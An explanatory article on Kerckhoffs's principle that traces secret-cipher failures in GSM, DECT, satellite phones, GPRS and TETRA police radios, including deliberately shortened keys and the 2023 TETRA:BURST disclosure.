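# Kerckhoffs's principle and undisclosed security claims, from police radio to private AI services

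## What Kerckhoffs's principle requires

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography, the craft of writing messages that only the intended reader can understand. It requires a cipher to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born teacher of German in Paris, published it in 1883 as advice to the French army. Engineers have since applied it to phones, police radios and online services. The principle comes up whenever a company asks customers to trust a security system whose workings it will not disclose. AI companies that promise private conversations are a recent case.

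### Cipher, key and design

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* describes one of the oldest, which Julius Caesar used to write to his friends by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn", and the friend moves each letter three places back. The design is the rule "shift every letter by the agreed number", and the key is the number. If the correspondents fear that somebody has guessed the number, they can agree on another without learning a new method.

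The design of a modern system includes much more: the algorithms that scramble the data, the protocols by which devices set up a connection, the software and the hardware. The key is still a short secret value, now a string of bits (zeros and ones). *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published by the American mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949, compares a cipher to a machine with controls. Letters go in, different letters come out, and the setting of the controls is the key. In Shannon's notation, setting number *i* applies a transformation T<sub>i</sub> to the message M to produce the scrambled text E = T<sub>i</sub>M. The receiver, who knows the setting, reverses the transformation, but an enemy with an identical machine still has to find *i*.

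### The six requirements of 1883

Kerckhoffs published his work as two articles in the *Journal des sciences militaires*, in January and February 1883, in response to the telegraph. Guillot (2013) explains in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* that messengers had carried secret dispatches, protected by code books, since the Renaissance. The telegraph connected many officers at many levels of command, so the army now had to protect an entire communication system. Kerckhoffs therefore distinguished between a few people exchanging letters for a while, who can use almost any ingenious trick, and army commanders, who need a method that will serve indefinitely. Commanders cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and they should carry nothing that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch.

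For that second case Kerckhoffs set six requirements:

1. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and its capture by the enemy must do no harm.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
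6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long series of rules.

Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three requirements, but that the first three were in dispute. Some authorities held that a military order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resists for that long is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, an enemy who has worked out the key from one message can immediately read every later message under that key.

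The second requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, and its meaning depends on what he meant by "secret". He was referring to the material part of the system (tables, code books and mechanical devices), and said explicitly that he did not mean the key. The French army relied on a code dictionary, a book that replaces words with numbers. Kerckhoffs argued that even without a treasonous clerk, if enough people hold copies, the enemy may obtain the system in any engagement in which one of them takes part. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake two towns.

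Kerckhoffs applied the rule even to a cipher that impressed him. The Austrian colonel Fleissner had improved the grille, a plate with holes that the writer rotates over a square of letters. The result seemed impossible to decipher, but Kerckhoffs still rejected it for war because it was secure only while the grille stayed secret.

Kerckhoffs thought that a cipher whose design the enemy knows could be unbreakable in practice but never mathematically. Shannon later proved that perfect secrecy is possible against such an enemy, provided there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Such a cipher needs keys far too long for an officer to memorise, so practical security was the right requirement for the short keys Kerckhoffs had in mind.

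### Why the key should be the only secret

Shannon restated the second requirement as "the enemy knows the system being used", a phrase cryptographers still repeat. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers. The first is that ordinary ignorance of the design can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type is one more thing to guess. This at most triples the work, which is less than adding two bits to the key would do. A wholly new design would be harder to guess, but his second answer covers that case too. Assuming that the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe", and it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

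The practical reason for putting all the secrecy in the key is that it makes a system easier to repair after that discovery. Guillot's version of the rule is that the secret part should be whatever is easiest to change. If a system's security depends on hidden hardware and software and somebody exposes them, the maker has to develop and test a replacement and get it to every user. Radios already in the field may need new chips. If only a key leaks, the operator generates and distributes a new one. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the point to all security systems, arguing that each secret is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

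That argument depends on the third requirement as well as the second, since a key that nobody can change is no better than a secret design. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, say that people often forget the third requirement. Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change keys is essential, but that an army would be wrong to count on changing them through all the upsets of a long campaign.

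### How long a key has to be

Once the enemy knows the design, the most direct attack is to try every key until one of them turns the intercepted text into something readable. The length of the key sets the amount of work. A key of N bits has 2<sup>N</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. For an attacker who tests a billion keys a second, the figures are these:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
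|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 million billion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 38 million years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. More machines shorten the time in proportion, so the last figure offers less security than it seems to. The *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a hypothetical machine of 1.2 billion one-dollar chips that could try every 80-bit key in a year. Official standards for key length have risen accordingly. NIST, the US standards institute, withdrew the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 2005, and a presentation by Roginsky on the US transition rules describes 80 bits as insufficient and 112 as the new level.

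The effective key length is the number in the table that matters. It is the number of bits an attacker has to guess, and it can be smaller than the advertised length. Suppose a radio's data sheet lists 80-bit keys, but its software computes all 80 bits from a 32-bit number. An attacker who knows this can try every 32-bit number in four seconds, running the same computation on each and testing the result. Without that knowledge, the attacker would need 38 million years to try every 80-bit key, and a customer reading the data sheet has no reason to expect a shorter search. Only the secrecy of its design protects such a radio, and Kerckhoffs's second requirement rules out depending on that secrecy. One of the ciphers in TETRA, a radio system that police forces use, shortened its keys from 80 bits to 32.

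A long key doesn't guarantee security either. If two correspondents scramble the alphabet completely instead of shifting it, they have about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, more than an 80-bit key offers. Yet Kerckhoffs solved an example in a few lines, starting from the fact that E is the most common letter in French and then filling in short words. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English are normally enough to leave only one possible solution. Brickell and colleagues call a method like Kerckhoffs's a shortcut attack, as opposed to brute force. Anyone can work out the brute-force time from the effective key length, but people have to study the design to find out whether a shortcut exists.

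### Surviving exposure, publication and independent analysis

People now use Kerckhoffs's name for several different demands. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, called the use of published algorithms a basic rule for cryptographers and traced it to 1883. Kerckhoffs's second requirement is narrower. Petitcolas points out that the method need not be public, and that its designers only have to treat it as public while they create it. Kerckhoffs ended his second article by announcing a new cipher device that met all his requirements, including the one about secrecy, and then declined to describe it for reasons of propriety. Strictly speaking, this is consistent with the requirement, because an owner may prefer not to reveal a device that would stay secure if revealed, though Guillot finds it an amusing contradiction.

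Kerckhoffs also wanted openness, but he argued for it separately. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, pupils could describe to anyone and neighbouring countries could copy. He thought officers who had learned how codebreakers work would stop making the blunders that reveal keys.

The case for publishing designs took its modern form in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed "open design" among eight principles for building secure computers. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, reproduces the page for a university security course. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that if protection rests on keys alone, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purposes. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any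 widely distributed system secret. They acknowledged in a footnote that support for the principle was not universal. Most specialists agreed that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some, especially those used to military security, would still keep the design secret to make an attack costlier and riskier.

Publishing a design allows reviewers to examine it but doesn't oblige them to. Kerckhoffs complained that French professors taught and recommended ciphers for war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. The methods were in the textbooks, but by his account France lacked any serious work on breaking them. More recently, WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, was a bad standard even though it was open. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, credit open discussion with exposing weaknesses that a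 cipher's designers had not thought of. That benefit depends on people with the skill and time to do the analysis and the freedom to publish what they find. For a customer, it also matters that the vendor neither chose nor paid them, which is what independent analysis means here.

A secret design may still be sound. The best-documented example is Skipjack, a cipher with 80-bit keys that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the government classified as secret. It was part of a scheme that let police with legal authority decrypt calls. In 1993 the government invited five outside experts, Brickell and colleagues, to inspect the cipher and report publicly. They assumed that an attacker knew the algorithm, and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy. The government kept it secret because disclosure would have let people build compatible devices without the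 police access and would have revealed NSA design techniques.

The five reviewers acknowledged that a review on the scale of the NSA's own would have taken many years of labour. They had about five weeks between their first meeting and their report. They concentrated on how the NSA had designed and evaluated the cipher, and added some tests of their own, which they ran on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff. The government had also picked the reviewers. Their report was much better evidence than a bare assurance, but it fell short of independent analysis.

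The government declassified Skipjack five years later, on 24 June 1998. The next day Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) released the results of several hours of work in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds, and they could break a version cut down to 16 rounds faster than by trying every key. They did not break the full cipher, but they thought the result suggested that it might not have a huge margin of safety. Schneier (2016), in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, saw nothing sinister in NIST's later move to drop Skipjack, because an 80-bit key and a 64-bit block had become too small as computers got faster. The 1993 verdict had therefore held up on the point that mattered to Kerckhoffs, that the cipher would stay secure once its design was known, but the public had no way to check this for five years.

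Outsiders can also analyse an unpublished design if they can obtain a device and take it apart, as researchers have done with phones and police radios. Customers cannot count on someone doing this, and the analysis is harder still when the system runs on the vendor's own computers and there is no device to buy.

Most buyers get less evidence than the public did in 1993, when five named experts described their methods and signed their conclusions. A vendor typically says only that its system is secure and the details are confidential. A company with a design as good as Skipjack could say this, but so could one whose system reduces 80-bit keys to 32 bits. What could a vendor show, short of the whole design, that would let a buyer tell the two apart?

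## Secret ciphers in mobile and cordless phones

Someone buying a phone in the 1990s could not tell whether its secret cipher was strong or weak. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) wrote the standards for GSM mobile calls, DECT cordless phones, satellite phones and GPRS mobile data. It published most of each standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Outsiders eventually obtained eight of these algorithms and found weaknesses in all of them.

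### GSM calls: A5/1 and A5/2

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile system, launched in the early 1990s. Earlier mobile networks had practically no security, and criminals listened to calls and cloned phones. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) explains that the politics of the 1980s kept strong cryptography from civilians, so GSM's designers aimed only to make a mobile call as private as one on a fixed line. GSM encrypts the radio link between the phone and the base station, but calls travel unprotected through the rest of the network.

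The first GSM cipher, A5/1, dates from 1988–89 and uses a 64-bit key. Export laws became an obstacle when operators outside Europe wanted GSM too. In March 1993 the operators' association, now called the GSMA, adopted a policy that reserved A5/1 for members of CEPT (the conference of European telecom administrations) and COCOM (the Western committee that restricted exports to communist countries). Most other countries would get a second cipher, A5/2. Some embargoed countries could have GSM only with encryption permanently disabled.

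ETSI's group of algorithm experts designed A5/2 in five months. ETSI published the group's conclusions in its *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) but kept the evaluation itself internal. Five organisations had evaluated the cipher, and their mathematical analysis had found nothing an eavesdropper could use in practice. Every member of the group declared A5/2 suitable for protecting calls. Operators had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the algorithm, and could then pass it to manufacturers on the same terms.

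A rough outline of A5/1 leaked first. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the algorithms of both A5/1 and A5/2 from an actual phone. Goldberg, Wagner and Green broke A5/2 almost immediately. In 2003 Barkan and colleagues showed that a personal computer could find an A5/2 key in less than a second, from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call. They also found a mistake in GSM itself. A phone used the same key whichever cipher the network chose, so if it supported A5/2, even its calls under stronger ciphers were at risk.

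The industry therefore had to remove A5/2 from phones as well as networks. The GSMA's security group proposed this in *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004). In *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), the developer Harald Welte, writing as laforge, says the industry took eight years, from 1999 to 2007, to close the security hole.

A5/1 lasted longer. The GSMA said in an undated public statement that academics had described theoretical attacks, but that nobody had developed a practical one for live networks. Barkan and colleagues had already argued that a medium-sized organisation could eavesdrop on A5/1. Around 2010, about twenty years after the cipher was designed, Nohl and colleagues presented the first practical attack that worked in nearly real time, according to *A5/1 is in the Air* (Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues, 2025).

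Some GSM keys were also shorter than advertised. An algorithm on the SIM card generates the 64-bit key, and one such algorithm, COMP128-2, produces only 54 bits, according to GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidelines* (2026).

The next cipher, A5/3, came out in 2002, and 3GPP, which writes mobile standards, agreed to publish the cipher's full specification and evaluation. The older A5/1 is still in use. Between December 2024 and March 2025, Koch and colleagues recorded 565,115 messages from base stations around Bonn specifying which cipher phones should use. On average, A5/1 accounted for about 3% of the messages on one of Germany's three largest networks, 16% on another and 54% on the third. The GSMA still recommends keeping A5/1 available for old devices and using A5/3 or the newer A5/4 wherever possible.

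### DECT cordless phones: DSAA and DSC

DECT connects a cordless phone to its base station at home or in an office. Baby monitors, door openers and payment terminals use it too. In *Attacks on DECT*, Tews put the number of base stations in Germany alone at about 30 million. The standard's security dates from 1992 and uses two algorithms. The DECT Standard Authentication Algorithm (DSAA) authenticates devices and generates keys, and the DECT Standard Cipher (DSC) encrypts the conversation. Only manufacturers who signed a confidentiality agreement received the algorithms.

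The first public account of attacks came sixteen years later, on 29 December 2008, in the talk *DECT* (Tews, Weinmann and Schuler, 2008). The speakers and their colleagues had reverse engineered DSAA. The following year, they published the algorithm and serious weaknesses in its components in *Attacks on the DECT authentication mechanisms* (Lucks, Schuler and colleagues, 2009), which also reported a common manufacturer error that could defeat DECT security completely. *DECT Security Analysis* (Tews, 2012) gave a full description of both algorithms and attacks on each.

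Another paper, *Interactive decryption of DECT phone calls*, reports that many combinations of phone and base station on the market never switched on DSC encryption and so sent every conversation in the clear. In the other devices the researchers examined, the base station checked the phone's identity, but the phone did not check the base station's. ETSI later added successors to both algorithms, DSAA2 and DSC2, which use the public AES cipher.

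### Satellite phones: GMR-1 and GMR-2

People use satellite phones at sea, in war zones and in places that ordinary networks do not reach. In 2001, ETSI published two competing standards for them, GMR-1 and GMR-2, but left out the ciphers. Thuraya's phones use GMR-1, and Inmarsat is the main user of GMR-2. People considered the encryption secure, according to Help Net Security's *Satellite telephony encryption cracked*, although no outsider had published a study of it.

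In 2012 Driessen, Hund and colleagues published the first security analysis of satellite phones, *Don't Trust Satellite Phones*. They recovered the ciphers of both standards, GMR-1 and GMR-2, from software updates that the providers offered for download. GMR-1's cipher was a variant of A5/2, which Goldberg, Wagner and Green had broken thirteen years earlier. Cryptography Engineering's *Satellite phone encryption is terrible. Anyone surprised?* estimated that a standard PC could find a GMR-1 key in about 30 minutes. GMR-2's cipher seemed to be new, and its weaknesses were even more serious.

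Britain's Ministry of Defence responded that its staff already had orders to send only unclassified information over such phones, according to The Hacker News' *Cryptographers : Satellite phones vulnerable to eavesdropping* (2012). Civilian customers had no such guidance. Five years later, GMR-2 was still in common use, and two Chinese researchers cut the time needed to decrypt some calls to a fraction of a second.

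### GPRS mobile data: GEA-1 and GEA-2

GPRS added data to GSM, and in the early 2000s it gave many people their first mobile internet connection. ETSI's experts designed its first cipher, GEA-1, between January and May 1998. They worked from two conflicting criteria: the cipher should be "generally exportable" under the restrictions then in force, and "the strength should be optimized taking into account the above requirement". It also had to last at least ten years.

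ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) publicly described GEA-1 as having a 64-bit key and offering "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping". Six national authorities had confirmed that companies could in principle export it. A team separate from the designers had evaluated the cipher, but ETSI withheld the team's report. Before the release, some manufacturers tested a modified version of the algorithm, but only for speed and complexity. Companies that wanted the real specification had to build or operate GPRS equipment, sign a confidentiality agreement and pay 1,000 ecus (the euro's predecessor) for numbered copies.

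Nohl and Melette reverse engineered GEA-1 and its successor GEA-2 in 2011 and recovered a GEA-1 key live on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the complete algorithms or the details of their method. ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) gave the first full public description and analysis of both ciphers, 23 years after GEA-1 was designed. The researchers got the algorithms from an anonymous source and confirmed that they were genuine by comparing the output with published test data and by connecting commercial phones.

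GEA-1 had an effective key length of 40 bits, not the advertised 64. An attacker who tests a billion keys a second would need about 585 years to try every 64-bit key, but only 18 minutes for 40 bits. In practice, Beierle and colleagues recovered a key in 25 minutes on average with four server processors, after a one-time preparation of half an hour. Websites and apps rarely added their own encryption in the early 2000s, so an eavesdropper on a network that used GEA-1 could read nearly everything a phone sent.

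Beierle and colleagues concluded, mainly from statistical evidence, that the designers had weakened GEA-1 deliberately. GEA-1 uses the key to set the starting positions of three internal registers. Two of these registers hold 64 bits in total and should have close to 2<sup>64</sup> possible starting combinations, but they have only 2<sup>40</sup>, a loss of 24 bits. To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers generated a million random versions of the two registers and measured the loss in each. The loss was under 5 bits in 99.8% of them and never more than 9. Amzaleg and Dinur also describe the weakness as presumably intentional in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

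The motive is less certain than the intent. ETSI had asked for an exportable cipher, but the documents it published do not specify a maximum strength. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that waived authorisation for using or importing any cipher whose keys an attacker could search in at most 2<sup>40</sup> trials. That limit matches GEA-1's strength exactly, but the waiver did not cover exports. The same decree exempted civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, including for export, and set no such limit on them. The decree therefore shows that 40 bits was a familiar regulatory threshold, but does not prove that France required it for GPRS. Charles Brookson, who chaired the GSMA's security group, gave more direct support for the export explanation. He wrote in 2001 that looser export rules had allowed an improved cipher, GEA-2, about a year after GEA-1.

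Beierle and colleagues found no sign of a planted weakness in GEA-2, but they could still break it with about 2<sup>45</sup> units of work instead of 2<sup>64</sup>. The attacker must know 1,600 bytes of the transmitted data in advance, and the researchers estimated that a full attack would take four months on the machine that broke GEA-1 in 25 minutes. They judged GEA-2 much harder to attack in practice than GEA-1, but still too weak for current use.

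They also tested phones released between 2016 and 2018, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, and found that every one still supported GEA-1 years after the ban. By then hardly any operator used the cipher, but its presence in a phone could expose data that the phone had sent under a stronger one. The researchers alerted the industry before publishing. From January 2021 the body that certifies phones could test whether they had dropped GEA-1. ETSI also decided that future smartphones should not support GEA-2 (Ruhr University Bochum, 2021). The GSMA's guidelines of January 2026 record the ban, but their entry for GEA-2 includes instructions both to support the cipher in devices and to remove it.

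### Deliberate weakening, dated design and error

The eight algorithms were weak for different reasons, and secrecy played a different part in each.

| Algorithm | Introduced | Made public by outsiders | Main reason for weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 | 1993 | 1999 | Weakened for export |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2011 in part, 2021 in full | Weakened, probably for export |
| A5/1 | 1988–89 | 1999 | Dated design |
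| GEA-2 | About 1999 | 2011 in part, 2021 in full | Dated design |
| GMR-1 | 2001 | 2012 | Dated design, derived from A5/2 |
| GMR-2 | 2001 | 2012 | Probably design error |
| DSAA and DSC | 1992 | DSAA 2009, DSC by 2012 | Dated design, plus manufacturers' errors |

Deliberate weakening depends most directly on secrecy. ETSI openly said that export rules had influenced A5/2 and GEA-1, but customers could not learn how much weaker this had made them. If ETSI had published GEA-1, any competent analyst could have reported its 40-bit strength in 1998, and operators could have decided whether to accept it. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, an ETSI official responsible for TETRA said that export controls had also constrained TEA1, a secret cipher for TETRA radios.

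Published ciphers also weaken with age. The key of DES, a public cipher, became too short, and the GSMA lists the 64-bit key as the limit on A5/3, whose design has been public since 2002. Secrecy delayed the discovery that the older designs needed replacing, most clearly with GMR-1. Researchers had broken A5/2 two years before ETSI published the satellite standards, but outsiders could not apply that result to satellite phones without knowing that the ciphers were related.

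Errors are the most mixed group. Reviewers might well have caught the flaws in GMR-2 if they had seen the algorithm, although the flaws alone do not show whether the designers made a mistake or followed an instruction. Publishing DSC would not have exposed the DECT phones that never encrypted anything, because the fault was in the products and not in the cipher. To find it, somebody had to build a receiver and listen.

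## TETRA, the secret encryption in police radios

ETSI also wrote the standard for TETRA, the most widely used police radio system outside the United States, and kept its encryption secret for about a quarter of a century. Outside researchers then reverse-engineered a radio and found that one of TETRA's four ciphers reduced 80-bit keys to 32 bits. ETSI recommended adding another layer of encryption to fix this, but two years later the same researchers found that a version of that layer also shortened its keys.

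### A public standard with secret ciphers

TETRA stands for Terrestrial Trunked Radio. In a trunked system, the network picks a channel for each call, so many users can share a limited set of frequencies. ETSI standardised TETRA in 1995, and organisations in more than 100 countries now use it. The emergency services of the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Sweden have their own TETRA networks. Airports, harbours and factories also use it, and utilities use it to send commands to remote equipment such as electrical substations.

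Most of the standard is public, including the message formats and the steps a radio and the network follow to check each other's identity. ETSI withheld two sets of algorithms. The authentication suite, TAA1, performs the identity checks, distributes keys and disguises each radio's identity on the air. The TETRA Encryption Algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, encrypt the link between the radio and the base station.

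According to *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), a company that wanted to see these algorithms had to satisfy ETSI that it was a "bona fide" manufacturer, sign a confidentiality agreement and build protection against reverse engineering into its products. Even firms that repaired or destroyed TEA2 equipment needed a licence.

ETSI advertised an 80-bit key for all four ciphers. The last column of this table gives the effective key length, as far as outsiders have established it.

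| Cipher | Intended users | Effective key length |
|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users worldwide, and some police and military forces outside Europe | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | European police, emergency services and military | 80 bits, no known reduction |
| TEA3 | Police and emergency services outside Europe | 80 bits, no known reduction |
| TEA4 | Commercial users, but hardly anyone adopted it | 56 bits |

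### The 2023 disclosure

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels work at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy that began studying TETRA on 1 January 2021. The non-profit NLnet Foundation paid for the project with support from the European Commission. The analysis was independent because neither ETSI nor a radio manufacturer chose or paid the researchers, and they always insisted on publishing in full.

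According to Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, researchers bought a common Motorola radio on eBay. They found software updates for it on amateur radio forums, but the ciphers in the updates were encrypted. The radio decrypted them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor built to keep its contents hidden from the rest of the device. The researchers got past this protection by exploiting several flaws, including one that leaked information through small differences in processing time. They recovered TAA1, TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3, but not TEA4, which Motorola did not offer.

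They learned that a team at Ruhr University Bochum had already obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum team had noticed the same weakness in TEA1 but did not intend to publish it. So at least one group outside ETSI's circle of manufacturers knew about the 32-bit keys while customers had no public warning.

Midnight Blue contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 14 December 2021. Meetings with police, intelligence agencies, ETSI and manufacturers followed in January 2022, and the NCSC distributed a preliminary warning in February. Its guidelines allow six months before publication for hardware flaws, but this case took more than a year and a half. NLnet's *TETRA Radio For Critical Comms Is Vulnerable, Researchers Show* (2023) attributes the delay to the critical uses of TETRA, the complexity of the repairs and the difficulty of finding its many vendors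 and users. The researchers announced their findings on 24 July 2023, partly to alert network owners whom nobody had reached privately. They published the technical details on 9 August, except for the algorithm that disguises radio identities, which they agreed to withhold until December.

They named the five vulnerabilities TETRA:BURST.

| Fault | Severity | What an attacker gains | Remedy offered in 2023 |
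|---|---|---|---|
| Radios accept the network's time from broadcasts that carry no proof of origin | Critical | Decryption of traffic under any TEA cipher | Firmware update and frequent key changes |
| TEA1 reduces its key to 32 bits | Critical | Decryption and forgery of TEA1 traffic | End-to-end encryption |
| Encrypted messages carry no proof that they are unaltered | High | Altered messages that a radio accepts | Firmware update and frequent key changes |
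| The disguise of radio identities is weak | High | Tracking of individual users | A new authentication suite, TAA2, in the long term |
| An attacker can force a session key of zero | Low | Interception of some traffic from a radio | Firmware update |

The fault in the network time worried European police most, because it affects TEA2 as well as TEA1. The encryption depends on the time, so an attacker who controls a radio's clock can make the radio encrypt two messages in the same way and work out one from the other. The researchers did this in a laboratory with a modified base station. On a real network, the attacker would also have to overpower the genuine signal. The researchers did not try this, but they considered it fairly easy where reception is poor.

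Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that none of these faults except the one in TEA1 had anything to do with the secret algorithms. This is true of the network time fault, which Meijer and colleagues say anyone could have found in the public standard. They suspect that the secrecy around TETRA's security had discouraged researchers from looking. But they could see the weak disguise of identities and the zero session key only once they had TAA1, which was also secret.

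### What 32 bits meant for TEA1's users

TEA1 shortens its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting, so about 281 trillion different 80-bit keys have the same effect as each shortened key. With one consumer graphics card, Meijer and colleagues tried every possible 32-bit value in 52 seconds. In another seven minutes they recovered the original 80-bit key, which is valid across the entire network, while the shortened key works on only one radio channel.

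An eavesdropper can decrypt TEA1 traffic without transmitting anything. Somebody could have recorded it years ago and decrypted it later, and the network's owner would have had no way to notice. The researchers advised users to treat TEA1 traffic as unencrypted.

For private security staff at a harbour, airport or railway, this means that outsiders may be able to listen to their calls. Utilities and railways also send commands by radio, and Midnight Blue warned that an attacker could insert false ones, for example to open circuit breakers in a substation or manipulate railway signals. Murgatroyd doubted this. He said that inserting messages was very different from reading them and would require a false base station, which TETRA's authentication was meant to keep out. The researchers disagreed, and in 2025 they demonstrated such an attack.

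TEA1's users had few options. No update can repair the cipher, because a radio with a corrected version could not communicate with radios still using the old one. Changing ciphers means updating or replacing every device, with no secure transition period. Meijer and colleagues wanted ETSI to open TEA2 to TEA1's users, but TEA2's licence restricted it to European public safety and military organisations. Owners could instead add another layer of encryption, either TETRA's optional end-to-end encryption or, for data, a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts everything sent between two points.

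### "Backdoor" or export control

Midnight Blue calls the reduction a backdoor because that step in the computation serves only to shrink the key. On the day of the announcement, ETSI (2023) rejected the word in a joint statement with The Critical Communications Association (TCCA), which represents the TETRA community. The two organisations said that national security agencies had helped to specify TETRA's security, and that export regulations "determine the strength of the encryption". Murgatroyd said of the 80-bit key in his interview with Zetter: "if it had 80 bits of entropy [effective key length], it wouldn't be exportable."

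Cees Jansen, one of TEA1's developers, supports ETSI's account. He worked at Philips Crypto, the Eindhoven company that developed the cipher in 1996–97 for ETSI's group of algorithm experts, according to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*. He told the museum that the short key was part of ETSI's specification and that TEA1 could not have received export approval without it. Jansen also disputes the word "backdoor". In Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), he points out that the developers did not hide the key reduction in a complicated function or table, so every company that implemented TEA1 must have seen it. Gert Roelofsen, who sat on ETSI's expert team for the Dutch telecom company KPN, told the newspaper *De Volkskrant* that the government had known about the reduction for 30 years.

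Midnight Blue and ETSI agree on most of the facts, including that the key was deliberately shortened to 32 bits. Midnight Blue accepts that weakened ciphers of this kind mostly resulted from export controls, and ETSI accepts that manufacturers knew the real key length but the public did not. Murgatroyd said that even ETSI's TETRA project learned of the reduction only when the algorithm experts delivered the finished cipher.

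They disagree about whether a weakness counts as a backdoor if manufacturers can see it but customers cannot. The "plain sight" Jansen described was limited to engineers whose employers had signed a confidentiality agreement. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that vendors would have been able to advise their customers on precautions. Murgatroyd said customers were responsible for making sure a system was secure enough for them, but conceded that this is difficult with a private algorithm. When Zetter asked why nobody had told people about the shorter key, he answered that the algorithms were private.

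Alich, Askeland and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, consider the word "backdoor" debatable. The weakness is obvious to anyone who has the description of the cipher, which counts against the word. But they also observe that ETSI could have complied with the export rules by openly specifying a 32-bit key, which counts in favor of it. The second argument is stronger, because export control explains why TEA1 was weak but not why buyers had to be left thinking that they were getting 80 bits.

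Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough to resist brute force 25 years earlier. The researchers tested this on a 1998 Toshiba laptop running Windows 95, which found a key in 12.5 hours. An attacker who did the same in 1998 could have decrypted months or years of traffic on one common type of TETRA network. All the radios on such a network share a key that the operator should replace every few weeks, but Alich and colleagues report that many operators never do.

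Nobody has shown publicly that this happened. ETSI said in July 2023 that it knew of no attacks on working networks, and Midnight Blue had no hard evidence of any either. Since an eavesdropper on TEA1 leaves no trace, the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that nobody was listening.

### Publication and the study of TEA3

ETSI had already introduced three replacement ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, in October 2022, and at first it kept them secret too. Murgatroyd told Zetter in July 2023 that governments had strongly recommended the secrecy, and that he did not expect it to change quickly.

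Within three months, in October 2023, the TETRA committee agreed by full consensus to publish all seven ciphers and both authentication suites. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that governments now widely relied on public algorithms such as AES. It added that public scrutiny lets people find and correct flaws before a cipher is widely used. The specifications appeared in 2024.

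The researchers had already published TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3, so ETSI's decision mattered most for the other four. Outsiders could now see that TEA4 had an effective key length of 56 bits. TEA7, a cipher for commercial users, takes a 192-bit key but also offers only 56 bits of protection against brute force. Work on the new standard had begun in 2019, so TEA7 may not have been a response to the researchers' warning about TEA1. Still, ETSI had again produced a cipher whose nominal key was much longer than its effective one. This time, however, Alich and colleagues could cite a 2024 ETSI document for the 56 bits.

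Public safety organisations in countries such as India, China and Mexico use TEA3. It has no obvious reduction in key length, but Meijer and colleagues noticed an irregularity in its substitution table, which replaces each possible byte with another. Such a table normally gives 256 different outputs for 256 inputs. In TEA3, two inputs give the same output, so one value never appears. Changing a single bit makes the table regular and brings its properties closer to those of the tables in TEA1 and TEA2, which suggests an accident. The researchers could not tell whether it was one, and they advised against using TEA3 until somebody had studied it.

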